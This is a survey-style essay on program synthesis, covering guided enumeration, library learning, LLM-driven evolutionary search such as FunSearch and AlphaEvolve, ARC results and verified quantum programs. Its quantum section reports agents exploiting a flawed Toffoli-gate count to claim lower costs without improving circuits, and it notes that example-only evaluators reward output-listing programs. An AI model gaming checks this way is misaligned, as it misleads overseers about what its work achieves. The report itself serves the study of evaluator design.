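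In the toy language, x+x+x solves two of the three examples. Probe gives every rule the same starting probability, which is 0.2 here. It then makes each rule's new probability proportional to the starting probability raised to the power 1-f, where f is the largest share of examples solved by any program using that rule. If x+x+x is the only partial solution, f is 2/3 for x and +, and 0 for the other rules. The probabilities of x and + rise to 0.33, and the others fall to 0.11. The search then finds the solution, x*x+2, within the first 89 programs instead of the first 237. Although x+x+x computes the wrong function, it helps the search because it shares x and + with the solution.

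Partial solutions can also contain irrelevant parts, so Probe learns only from the most probable program it finds for each set of solved examples. In one task, the program had to remove all angle brackets from a text, using an operation that replaces only the first match. The solution repeats this operation six times. Enumeration by length failed to find it in 20 minutes, but Probe found it in 23 seconds.

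Probe solved 91 of 140 tasks under a ten-minute limit. Unguided bottom-up search solved 44, and EuPhony, a synthesiser guided by probabilities learned from existing solutions, solved 50. The SMT-based solver CVC4 solved more than Probe, but its programs were nine times as long on average. On the few tasks with additional test data, CVC4's programs were right 68% of the time and Probe's were always right.

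Both Probe and BUSTLE round their costs to whole numbers, which can hide small differences between likely and unlikely programs. Ameen and Lelis describe a case in which Probe might try more than 910 million programs before finding the solution, while Bee Search, which doesn't round, tries about a million.

Shi, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *CrossBeam*, gave the network more control by having it choose which stored expressions to combine next, rather than adjust the order of an enumeration. They trained it on its own searches, so that it learned from the situations its choices led to. On text tasks and logic programs, *CrossBeam* explored a much smaller part of the program space than earlier methods.

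### When guidance is worth its cost

A blind search can be faster overall than one guided by a neural network, even if the network makes better choices, because running the network takes time. At DeepCoder's rate of three million programs per second, a blind search could try 3,000 programs during a network call that takes one millisecond. DeepCoder and Heap Search call the network only once per task, so the delay hardly matters. BUSTLE uses its network to score expressions throughout the search, and Odena and colleagues report that running an expression is orders of magnitude faster than running even a small network. They therefore gave the network simple inputs and had it score hundreds of expressions at a time, which made the search faster overall.

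Comparisons that count programs instead of time leave out the time a network adds. In *Program Synthesis Through Reinforcement Learning Guided Tree Search*, Simmons-Edler, Miltner and Seung (2018) trained a network during each search to choose the next line of machine code. With a limit of 20,000 programs per task, their method solved up to five times as many of the harder tasks as a random search like STOKE's. It remained competitive when the random search could try 50 times as many programs. But they acknowledge that a search without a network gets through 20,000 programs in much less time, so the result doesn't establish that their method was faster.

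Training on random programs is another problem, because they may look nothing like the programs people want. Odena and colleagues warn that networks trained this way don't always do well on human-written tasks. RobustFill and BUSTLE both did well on such tasks, and they attribute BUSTLE's success partly to its use of general questions about outputs. DeepCoder's speed-ups are weak evidence of how well it would do on human-written tasks, since its test programs came from the same source as its training programs.

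Longer programs remain difficult to find even with a good guide. If each right choice has a probability of 0.8, a program that requires ten choices takes nine guesses on average, one that requires 50 takes about 70,000, and one that requires 100 takes 4.9 billion. Balog and colleagues also trained a network to write whole programs, but it did about as well as their other methods only on programs of one or two steps. DeepCoder did better on programs longer than those it was trained on, partly because the search could add functions the network had missed.

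General language models now do much of the work that networks like RobustFill's used to do. Like those networks, they write programs symbol by symbol, but they are trained on large collections of human-written code and can follow instructions in ordinary language. Frieder's ARC agents use one, for example. In their 2025 review, Arnania and colleagues describe this shift but still include neurally guided search among the basic methods of hybrid synthesis.

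Smaller guides make the most sense where the language is narrow and each try takes little compute. Hand-written pattern-matchers can guide the search instead of neural networks, as they do in AlexNot.

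## Learning reusable subroutines

A neural guide helps a search pick the right building block at each step. Library learning reduces the number of steps by finding subroutines that recur in solved tasks and adding them to the language.

Suppose a task takes 12 choices among 10 building blocks, which allows 10^12 sequences. If one new subroutine replaces six of those choices, the solution takes seven choices among 11 building blocks. That leaves about 19.5 million (11^7) sequences, so the search is about 51,000 times shorter.

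The subroutine also adds an option to every choice in every other task. A 12-choice task that doesn't use it now has 11^12, or about 3.1 trillion, possible sequences, and takes about three times as long to search. If every task originally had 12 choices, the subroutine would reduce the total search time only if more than two thirds of the tasks used it. Adding ten useless subroutines would make each search 4,096 times as long.

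*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes the difficulty of a search as roughly its breadth raised to the power of its depth. A library of subroutines makes programs shorter, which reduces the depth, but it also adds breadth because the search has more options at each step. A guide can reduce the breadth again by giving a subroutine a low probability on tasks that don't seem to need it.

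### DreamCoder's cycle

DreamCoder builds on Exploration-Compression, an algorithm that Eyal Dechter and others published in 2013. Exploration-Compression alternated between searching for programs and moving the parts they shared into a library. A 2018 successor, EC², added a neural guide, and DreamCoder added a more thorough way of finding shared parts. It repeats three phases:

1. Wake: DreamCoder tries to solve the training tasks by enumerating programs, starting with those its network considers most probable. It keeps up to five solutions for each task.
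2. Abstraction: It adds the subroutines that most reduce the total description length, which is the length of the library plus the length of the solutions rewritten to use it.
3. Dreaming: It trains the network half on solved tasks and half on made-up ones. To make up a task, it draws a random program from the library and runs it on inputs from the training tasks. It then searches for the best solution to the new task and trains the network to predict that solution.

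The made-up tasks matter because DreamCoder typically has only 100 to 200 real ones, too few to train a large network.

The toy language shows how the abstraction phase selects subroutines. Suppose the solutions so far are (x+1)*(x+1)+2, (x+2)*(x+2)+1 and (x+x+1)*(x+x+1), which have 29 symbols in total. A subroutine sq(a) = a*a shortens them to sq(x+1)+2, sq(x+2)+1 and sq(x+x+1), which have six symbols each. The definition adds three more, for a total of 21. If the first program were the only solution, adding the subroutine would leave the total at nine symbols, so there would be no reason to add it.

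Shared structure is often harder to see than this. Ellis and colleagues give the example of two programs, one that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number. In a very basic language, both are complicated recursive code, and only rewriting them reveals the subroutine they share, map, which applies any given function to every element of a list. There are about 10^14 ways to rewrite the programs within DreamCoder's limits, and listing them would take centuries. DreamCoder instead stores them in a version space, like FlashFill's, which has about a million nodes and can be computed in minutes.

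DreamCoder builds later subroutines from earlier ones. In the list domain, it first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest element, then used that to find the nth largest, and finally used that to sort. The search found the sorting program, which makes five function calls, in under ten minutes. The same program makes 32 calls when written in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

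### What DreamCoder solved

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains: lists, text editing, line drawings, block towers, text patterns, formulas for curves, physical laws and basic recursive functions. The text-editing test used 108 tasks from a 2017 synthesis competition. With ten minutes per task, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of them before training and 79.6% afterwards, and the average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. With an hour and eight processors per task, as in the competition, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for CVC4, the competition's best synthesiser. DreamCoder used the same learned library for every task, whereas the competition supplied a hand-made set of building blocks for each one.

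To see which parts of DreamCoder mattered, Ellis and colleagues removed either the network or the library learning. They also compared it with Exploration-Compression, a RobustFill-style network, and a plain enumerator that had 24 hours per task. DreamCoder solved the most held-out tasks in every domain they compared. The gap was widest for drawings and towers, where DreamCoder solved nearly 100% and none of the alternatives passed 60%. Library depth, the number of layers of subroutines, correlated with the share of tasks solved (0.79). This is weaker evidence than the removal experiments, because libraries also deepen during training.

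For physics, DreamCoder started with arithmetic, a few list operations, and numerical data for 60 laws and identities. After eight cycles it had learned 93% of them. Along the way it built vector operations and a general inverse-square formula, which it used for gravity and electric force.

Training for each domain usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. Learning 20 basic list functions from a handful of operations from 1959 Lisp took five days on 64 processors, or about a year of processor time.

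### Stitch and babble

Much of DreamCoder's computation goes into rewriting programs in every possible way before looking for shared parts. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson et al., 2022) introduces Stitch, which skips the rewriting. Stitch builds a subroutine from the top down, starting with a placeholder, and checks at each step which parts of the solved programs the unfinished subroutine matches.

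Filling a hole can never increase the number of places where the subroutine fits, and each use can save at most the number of symbols in the code it replaces. The total size of the code it fits is therefore an upper limit on the saving. In the toy example, sq saves eight symbols. The unfinished subroutine (□+2)*□ fits only (x+2)*(x+2), which has seven symbols, so Stitch can discard it and every subroutine that could be made by filling its holes. After finding the best subroutine, Stitch rewrites all the programs with it and repeats the search, so later subroutines can build on earlier ones.

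On solutions from DreamCoder's own runs, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as DreamCoder's abstraction phase and used about a hundredth of the memory. It compressed the programs at least as well except on some list tasks, where it did worse because Stitch by itself can't find subroutines, such as map, that take another function as input. When Bowers and colleagues combined a slower version of Stitch with a little of DreamCoder's rewriting, the combination found map and four similar subroutines in 51 minutes, compared with 63 hours for DreamCoder.

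Stitch also handles much larger collections. Bowers and colleagues ran it on eight sets of 250 drawing and building programs, with average lengths of 76 to 189 symbols, and it took between a quarter of a second and 77 seconds per set. DreamCoder found no subroutines, even with hours of computing and 256 gigabytes of memory. Stitch's subroutines made new programs from the same sets 2.6 to 11.6 times shorter. They shortened the programs it had learned from only slightly more, so the subroutines generalised beyond those programs.

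Stitch compares only the written form of programs, so it can miss parts that mean the same thing. The expressions 2+1 and 1+3 both add 1 to a number, but the 1 is on different sides. *babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user supply equations, such as a+b = b+a, and uses them to build an e-graph, the structure that stores many equivalent programs at once. It then compares pairs of expressions in the e-graph, keeps what they share and replaces what differs with a variable. In this example, the e-graph also contains 3+1 as another form of 1+3, and comparing 3+1 with 2+1 gives x+1.

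Cao and colleagues show the effect on three drawings made of polygons, some enlarged and some not. Without equations, the best subroutine draws a polygon of fixed size, and the programs shrink from 196 symbols in total to 81. Given the equation that any figure equals itself scaled by 1, babble finds a subroutine that draws polygons of any size, and the total falls to 72.

On DreamCoder's benchmarks, babble compressed better than DreamCoder and was 10 to 100 times as fast. It compressed one set of 250 drawings of nuts and bolts from 19,009 symbols to 2,059 without equations and to 1,744 with them. But an expert has to write the equations for each domain, and babble's shortcuts may miss the best library. Cao and colleagues compare babble's method with Stitch's, but they don't compare the two systems' speeds.

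### LILO and the effect of names

Stitch labels its subroutines with names such as fn_42, which mean nothing to a reader. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to give them better names. In each round, OpenAI's Codex model first writes programs, given a list of the library's subroutines, some solved examples and a description of the task in words. An enumerative search then looks for more solutions, and Stitch compresses all the solutions. Finally, another language model writes a name and a short description for each subroutine, based on examples of how the solutions use it.

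In the text domain, for instance, Stitch extracted the expression "a or e or i or o or u", which the model named vowel_regex. A later subroutine for replacing consonants uses "not vowel_regex". The model's labels are not always right. It described one polygon subroutine as doubling the length of each side, but the length stays the same.

Grand and colleagues tested several versions on new tasks in three domains. These are the average percentages solved over three runs:

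| Method | Text | Questions about scenes | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with task descriptions | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and enumeration, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Language model with unnamed library | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model with named library | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| LILO (named library and enumeration) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

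Names improved results by 9.7 percentage points on text and 2.3 on scenes, but made no difference on drawings. Even with names, the language model did worse with the library than without it in all three domains. The full system beat the version without a library by less than a point on text and scenes. It led by 11 points on drawings, but this lead is uncertain because the results of single runs had a standard deviation of 22 points.

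The same libraries also greatly improved plain enumeration. Grand and colleagues turned off the language model and compared search using LILO's finished libraries with search using the original languages. The libraries raised the share of tasks solved from 22.0% to 64.3% for text, from 29.1% to 92.6% for scenes and from 0.9% to 41.1% for drawings.

A likely reason for the difference is that extra length adds far fewer guesses when a language model writes the program. If a model gets each choice right with a probability of 0.99, it needs 1.13 guesses on average to find a 12-choice program and 1.07 to find a seven-choice one. The library therefore saves almost no guesses, and unfamiliar subroutines may lower the probability of getting each choice right.

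### Do language models reuse what they store?

Several later systems have the language model build the library, without a tool like Stitch. LEGO-Prover, for example, turns English proofs into proofs that the proof checker Isabelle can verify, and stores lemmas (small proved results) for later use. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, checked whether it reuses them. They ran it with three OpenAI models and collected 273 successful proofs. Nineteen contained a stored lemma word for word, but no lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof.

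LEGO-Prover could still benefit from old lemmas by adapting them instead of copying them, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured how much of each lemma reappeared in the proofs. Lemmas that the model had seen were more likely than unseen ones to resemble part of one proof, but no more likely to resemble parts of two. The lemmas seem to have been too specific to help with a second problem.

LEGO-Prover nevertheless solved more problems than a simpler method with two of the three models, when both had the same number of attempts. But each of its attempts used about six times as much computing, or 14 times with o3-mini. With equal computing, the advantage disappeared:

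| Model | Simpler method | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

Because of the cost, GPT-4o was tested on only a fifth of the problems and o3-mini on only a tenth, so the rows are not comparable.

The evaluation of TroVE, which stores Python functions for solving maths problems, had a similar flaw. Its developers reported that it solved 20% of a set of competition problems, compared with 12% for the same model without a library. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025), Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave both methods 15 calls to the model per problem. The method without a library then solved 24%. TroVE solved 22%, or 25% after they corrected an error in how it chose its final answer. *Library Learning Doesn't*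 (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) had already found that reuse contributed little to the results of either system.

These tests used models that are now old. TroVE used a version of CodeLlama with seven billion parameters, which was small even then. The problems may also have had little in common, leaving few chances for reuse.

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) contains 126 tasks designed to offer many chances for reuse. A typical task asks an agent, a language model that can use software tools, to analyse the history of five code repositories in the same way. The agent can save a sequence of tool calls as a small program and run it again on new inputs. GPT-5.2 solved 90% of the tasks with this option and 87% without it. On tasks it solved both ways, the option reduced the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) by 79%, and the average cost fell from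 $1.77 to $0.43.

The agents used less computing, so extra computing can't explain this result. But some of the saving probably comes from running several steps as one program, because the model no longer has to read and copy the intermediate results. This would help even if the agent ran the program only once. Chen and colleagues also found that programs built in many layers were less reliable than simple ones, because errors spread from one layer to the next. DreamCoder did best with deep libraries, but it kept only subroutines from programs that had already solved a task.

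The computing used to build a library can also be easy to miss. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of such evaluations, points out that an agent that collected its library beforehand may take fewer steps on a task without using less computing overall.

The library's contents matter too. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) reports an experiment that split agents' libraries in half by a score that predicts each entry's usefulness from its description alone. On 417 tasks involving everyday apps, agents scored 15.4 with the half rated more useful and 10.2 with the other half, though the comparison doesn't show whether either half was better than no library. In a case study in *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable skills for agents, skills that people had selected worked better than those the agents wrote themselves. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues had already suspected that self-written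 entries were a weakness of LEGO-Prover, and suggested leaving the compression to a tool like Stitch, as LILO does.

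## Language models that write candidate programs

A language model can write a whole program in one go, and it can also revise one. Most systems that search for programs with a language model use both abilities in a loop:

1. The system shows the model the task and a few of the best programs so far, with their scores.
2. The model writes a new program or edits one of those it was shown.
3. An evaluator, which is ordinary software, runs the new program and scores it.
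4. The system stores the program and its score, and the best stored programs go into later prompts.

This is genetic programming with better-informed mutations. Suppose the best program so far for 1→3, 2→6 and 3→11 is x*x+x, which gives 2, 6 and 12. There are eight ways to change one of its symbols, and only replacing the last x with a 2 solves the task, so a random mutation has a one in eight chance of finding it. A language model can work out that the desired outputs minus x*x are 2, 2 and 2, and make that edit at once. The advantage is much larger in a program of a hundred lines, because most random changes to working code break it.

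Because the model can write Python, people no longer have to design a domain-specific language. Its training on human code also makes it a guide to which programs are likely, which people used to specify by hand. *DGA₂D* (2026) notes that earlier systems for designing algorithms automatically were limited by their hand-defined operators and search spaces. People still usually design the loop. As *HEMO* (2026) points out, they decide which past attempts the model is given, when the evaluator runs and what the system stores.

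Unlike the narrow language, Python allows programs that simply list the desired outputs. Models seldom write such programs in honest attempts at the task, but an evaluator that only checks the examples gives these programs a perfect score.

A language model that writes candidate programs still needs an evaluator to check them. If a model writes a correct program only 2% of the time, a hundred independent attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one, but nobody would know which one it was without a reliable test. If the test is flawed, a better model is also better at finding incorrect programs that pass it.

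### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) made this kind of search widely known. The user supplies an evaluator and a program with one short function left to improve. Each prompt contains earlier versions of the function sorted by score, and the model writes the next version. FunSearch divides its programs into several populations, or islands, which evolve separately so that one mediocre idea can't spread to all of them. It periodically discards the programs on the worst islands and restarts those islands with good programs from the others.

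FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions along each of n dimensions, chosen so that no three points lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). The goal is to find the largest one. In eight dimensions the grid has 3^8 = 6,561 points, so there are 2^6561 possible sets of points. FunSearch searched for a function that gives each point a priority, rather than searching through the sets themselves. A fixed piece of code then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. The best function produced a cap set of 512 points, when the largest known had 496.

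AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, applies the same loop to much larger programs. FunSearch changed a function of 10 to 20 lines and typically needed millions of samples from its model. AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines, in any programming language, and thousands of samples can be enough. The user marks the parts of the code that AlphaEvolve may change. Two Gemini models propose edits, a fast one for many ideas and a stronger one for fewer but better ideas. An edit usually gives a passage from the current program and its replacement, so the model doesn't have to copy out the rest.

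Evaluation can take hours and run on many machines at once. To save computation, AlphaEvolve can start with easy tests and give the harder ones only to programs that pass. Its database combines islands with a method that keeps the best program of each of several kinds, even if programs of another kind score higher. Lexicase selection has a similar purpose.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. The reduction grows for larger matrices, which can be split repeatedly into 4×4 grids of blocks. With ten levels of splitting, enough for matrices with about a million rows, the new method needs 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in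 about 20%.

AlphaEvolve has also been used to improve computer systems. It wrote a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It also made a routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. Such tasks suit the method because a simulator or a timer can score each attempt.

AlphaEvolve's developers tested which parts of the system mattered by removing or limiting them one at a time on two problems: multiplying matrices and finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In one version, every prompt contained the original program instead of the best ones found so far. Other versions left out the background information about the problem, allowed changes to only one function, or used only a small model. All of them did worse than the full system, so with the models of 2025, building on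 earlier attempts worked better than repeatedly starting from the same program.

### Writing a program or predicting the answer

For puzzles such as ARC, a model can also skip the program and write the output grid directly. The RobustFill paper had reported that writing a program worked better for spreadsheet tasks. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison on ARC-AGI-1. It uses "induction" for inferring a program and running it, and "transduction" for predicting the answer directly.

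They began with 100 Python programs that people had written to solve training puzzles. Each came with a second function that generated suitable input grids at random. Language models then recombined these into 100,000 new puzzles with known solutions. Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters, on the same puzzles. One copy learned to write the program and the other to write the grid. They also combined the two, using direct prediction only when none of the programs reproduced the demonstration pairs. These are the percentages of 400 validation puzzles that each method solved in two tries:

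| Method | Puzzle descriptions by GPT-4o mini | Puzzle descriptions by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs (2,048 samples) | 11.07 | 18.78 |
| Direct prediction | 13.50 | 15.25 |
| Combination | 19.50 | 26.50 |

If the combination solved only puzzles that at least one of the methods had solved, the right-hand column implies that at most 7.5% of the puzzles, or about 30, were solved by both methods. That is fewer than half of the puzzles that either one solved. To check whether this was chance, Li and colleagues trained many models from different random starting points, and models of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles. Programs did better on puzzles that required exact computation or several concepts at once, while direct prediction did better when the rule depended on a looser visual impression.

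Better training puzzles helped the model that wrote programs much more than the model that predicted answers directly. The program-writing model also improved as it drew more samples, because it could check each program against the demonstration pairs. About 9% of the programs that passed this check still gave the wrong answer for the test grid. Roughly half of these errors were on puzzles where most of the passing programs were right, so a majority vote would have corrected them.

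Attempts that fail the test can still be useful for training. In the toy language, x+x+x is wrong for 1→3, 2→6 and 3→11, but it correctly solves a different task, 1→3, 2→6 and 3→9. SOAR, a system by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, relabels its failed programs this way. It alternates between using a language model to write and revise programs in an evolutionary search and training the model further on what the search produced. According to ARC Prize (2025), SOAR solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 with open-source models, without a hand-made language or a collection of human solutions. DreamCoder's dreaming phase had a similar purpose, but SOAR's training tasks come from programs the model wrote while trying to solve real puzzles.

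### From 24% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest. NVARC, which won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 with 24.03%, relied on test-time training rather than writing programs. In test-time training, a network already trained on many puzzles trains a little more on the new puzzle's demonstration pairs, usually with rotated or recoloured copies, before predicting the answer.

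Developers working outside the contest could use commercial models, and several built systems that evolved a separate solution for each puzzle. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists two from 2025. Eric Pang's system wrote Python and built up a library of subroutines, as DreamCoder does. It scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Jeremy Berman also evolved Python programs at first, then switched to English instructions and scored 79.6% and 29.4%. An English instruction can describe a vague visual rule more easily than code can. But a language model has to carry it out, so a correct instruction can still lead to a wrong grid.

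The company Poetiq built a loop around existing models. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the model writes code for each puzzle, and the system runs the code, checks it and fixes errors, then combines the results of several independent runs. ARC Prize found that the loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

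The model was the same in both cases, so this is better evidence about the loop than a comparison between contest entries. But it doesn't isolate the effect of writing code, because the loop cost 38 times as much and some of the gain may have come from making more attempts and combining them, as with the library systems that lost their advantage when the simpler method was given equal computing.

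In 2026 the contest's target was 85% on the private puzzles. Four teams passed it, according to Faisal. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. All the winning solutions run offline, without calling a commercial model over the internet. ARC Prize announced in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* that 2026 would be the benchmark's last year in an official contest.

The program-writing agents that Frieder describes were among the top entries. They ran on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and worked on each puzzle independently, in separate workspaces. A refiner then inspected their solutions and revised the candidate output grids. To fit onto the contest's hardware, the model was compressed by leaving out some of its components and storing others at three bits per number, then trained to imitate the original. The system had twelve hours for the contest's 240 puzzles, an average of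 three minutes each.

Agents that write programs can get close to the winning result, as the score of 87.22 on the public leaderboard shows, but it is unclear how much of that score the programs account for. The refiner could change an output grid, so the final answer didn't have to come from a program. One of the selected submissions also used a version of the model further trained with reinforcement learning. Unlike NVARC's test-time training, this training was finished before the run. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than to any one component.

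The models had also improved, partly because they had learned more about the puzzles in training. ARC grids represent colours as numbers. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained many ARC puzzles, but it couldn't tell how much this had helped. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard, so beating the 2025 winner's score didn't require a large language model.

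### One query instead of a search

If models keep improving, a single answer may be good enough without an elaborate loop. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) tested this in operations research, the study of how to run things like warehouses and factories efficiently. The problems concerned how much stock to order, which job a machine should do next, and which products a shop should offer. In the harder version of the test, the model received a mathematical description of a class of problems and had to return one algorithm for the whole class before seeing the test cases. Baek used one prompt per class, with no hints or tuning.

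The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well as specialised methods or better. For each test case, the comparison was with the best of the methods in the research paper that the case came from. "No worse" means within 0.1% of that method or better:

| Problem | Test cases | Average gain over best method | Cases no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering stock when customers won't wait, fixed delivery time | 19 | 1.27% | 94.7% |
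| Ordering from two suppliers | 6 | -0.03% | 83.3% |
| Supplying several shops from a warehouse | 2 | 11.21% | 100% |
| Factory line where jobs return to the same machines | 6 | 5.00% | 83.3% |
| Choosing products to offer, simplest version | 628 | 0.00% | 100% |

For the two-supplier problem, the best method was an exact solution, so no algorithm could have done better. The published cases might have been in the model's training data, so Baek also ran the finished stock-ordering algorithms on new cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's algorithms still beat the best tuned method every time. On the new cases with fixed delivery times, an algorithm by GPT-5.1, which was released less than eight months before GPT-5.6 Sol, had costs that averaged 98.4% higher than the best method's.

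Within a single query, the model could run Python for up to an hour of computing time before it answered, so it could simulate candidate algorithms and revise them. Baek repeated the test without letting the model run Python. On a small queueing problem, the algorithm's cost rose from 0.003% above the optimum to 9.74% above it. On the factory line, the algorithm went from 5.0% better than the best earlier method to 2.4% worse. The stock-ordering algorithms worsened by less than half a percentage point.

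A likely reason is that the returned algorithm could search later, since it had up to 30 seconds for each case. When the model had to give a solution for a single stock-ordering case and couldn't run code, it usually used a simple formula. Five of its six solutions were 3.5% to 13% worse than the best tuned method. So search still contributed to many of these results, but the model or its algorithm did the searching, without a loop that people had designed.

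The use of language models to write candidate programs is spreading. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) gives an agent an ordinary coding environment but no evolutionary loop, and has it write complete methods for solving large scheduling problems.

Baek's model mostly adapted ideas that were already in the literature. For the inventory problem with fixed delivery times, it added one tuned term to a known rule. It did much worse when one algorithm had to cover all the queueing problems. Three of 100 algorithms from repeated queries didn't work at all. A short test run would catch most failures like these, which is one reason to keep an evaluator even when the first answer is usually good.

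Larger and less tidy problems are harder. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 180 problems from research papers, with up to ten million variables and constraints. The model reads a description in ordinary language, writes one program and gets a few chances to fix errors that stop the program from running. The model succeeds on a test case if its program takes no longer than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, and finds a solution within 1% of Gurobi's. Claude Fable 5, the strongest model tested, succeeded on only 39% of the large cases, even though its programs were allowed to call Gurobi.

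The two studies are compatible, since Baek's problems were smaller, came with a complete mathematical description and didn't require programs to match a solver's speed. Gurobi is also a demanding standard, although in 46% of the large cases it can't prove within an hour that it has found the best solution. The 39% shows that one program per problem often isn't enough at this scale, but it doesn't show that a search would close the gap. To find out, Wang and colleagues are organising a contest, starting in January 2027, in which teams build agents that design, test and improve algorithms for many problems at once.

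### Programs too large to test

Most candidate quantum programs can't be tested by running them, because existing quantum computers are too small and ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted cases. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the proof checker Lean as the evaluator. For each task, researchers wrote a file that stated what the program must do and how to count the resources it uses, with blanks for the program, its claimed resource count and proofs that both were correct. Teams of Gemini 4 agents then filled in the blanks and revised their work when Lean reported errors.

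The cost of a program was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, a type of operation that is expensive on error-corrected quantum computers. The agents reduced it on four tasks:

| Task | Previous cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the arcsine function | more than 1.08·10^8 | 3.70·10^5 | more than 290-fold |
| Energy loss of particles in fusion fuel | 5.42·10^15 | 4.59·10^14 | 11.8-fold |
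| A light-driven chemical reaction | 4.98·10^15 | 6.06·10^14 | 8.2-fold |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09·10^12 | 4.37·10^11 | 2.5-fold |

The agents achieved most of the arcsine improvement without proofs. They first restricted themselves to circuits that an ordinary computer can check in seconds, which cut the cost by a factor of about 260, to 4.15·10^5. They then lifted the restriction and used Lean, which reduced the cost by another 11%. Proofs were essential for the three simulations of physics and chemistry, which need hundreds or thousands of qubits.

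The search also kept improving on programs that were already correct. On the chemical reaction, a different team took the record eight times after the first team's initial run. Teams shared verified programs, useful lemmas and dead ends on a wiki, and discussed unproved ideas at scheduled conferences. The largest reduction on this task, 34%, began as one team's proposal at a conference, which another team refined and proved. On average across the three simulations, Shirobokov and colleagues attribute 61% of the improvement to ideas from within a team, 24% to conferences and 15% to shared files. These figures cover the period when both ways of sharing were in use, and they are approximate because one proof often combined ideas from several places.

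An agent that can edit its own files might make its task easier by weakening a theorem, changing a definition or adding a convenient axiom. To prevent this, a separate verifier compared every submission with a frozen copy of the specification. But freezing a specification also preserves its mistakes. Some agents found a flaw in how a specification counted Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit only if two others are both 1. They used it to report a lower count without improving the circuit. The verifier accepted these submissions because the count was correct under the rules as written, and the loophole remained until the specification was revised.

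Specifications can also be too strict. To match earlier work, the specification for the chemical reaction required a correct result for every possible input state, including states that electrons can never be in. That ruled out any more efficient program that works only for the states that occur in nature.

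## World models written as programs

A world model predicts what will happen next, given the current situation and an action. Most world models in machine learning are neural networks, which need a lot of data and can still make basic mistakes. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) mentions one that sometimes predicts that a player will walk through a wall, even after training on almost 100 hours of observations.

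A program can do the same job, with a record of past steps as its specification. Each step consists of a situation, an action and a result. Suppose a robot in a corridor of numbered cells moves right from cell 2 to cell 3, then right again to cell 4. The rule "moving right adds 1" fits both steps. A third move right takes the robot to cell 5, but a fourth leaves it there, so the rule is wrong. The program min(x+1, 5) fits all four steps. This is counterexample-guided synthesis with the world in place of the verifier, except that the program is tested only on the actions the robot takes. If the robot has never moved left, the record contains no evidence about the other end of the corridor.

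A person can read this program and edit it if the corridor turns out to be longer. A computer can rerun it on the whole record after every change, and can also use it to plan by simulating actions before taking them. With four possible actions, there are 65,536 sequences of eight actions, few enough to simulate but far too many to try in reality.

### Many small rules instead of one program

WorldCoder, a system from 2024, has a language model write one Python program that describes an entire environment and repair the program when a prediction fails. This worked in simple grid worlds but not in more complex environments. One difficulty is that all the rules have to be right at once. If a game has 100 rules and a language model gets each one right with a probability of 0.95, it writes a fully correct program only about once in 169 attempts. If it could check each rule separately and rewrite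 only the wrong ones, it would write about 105 rules in total.

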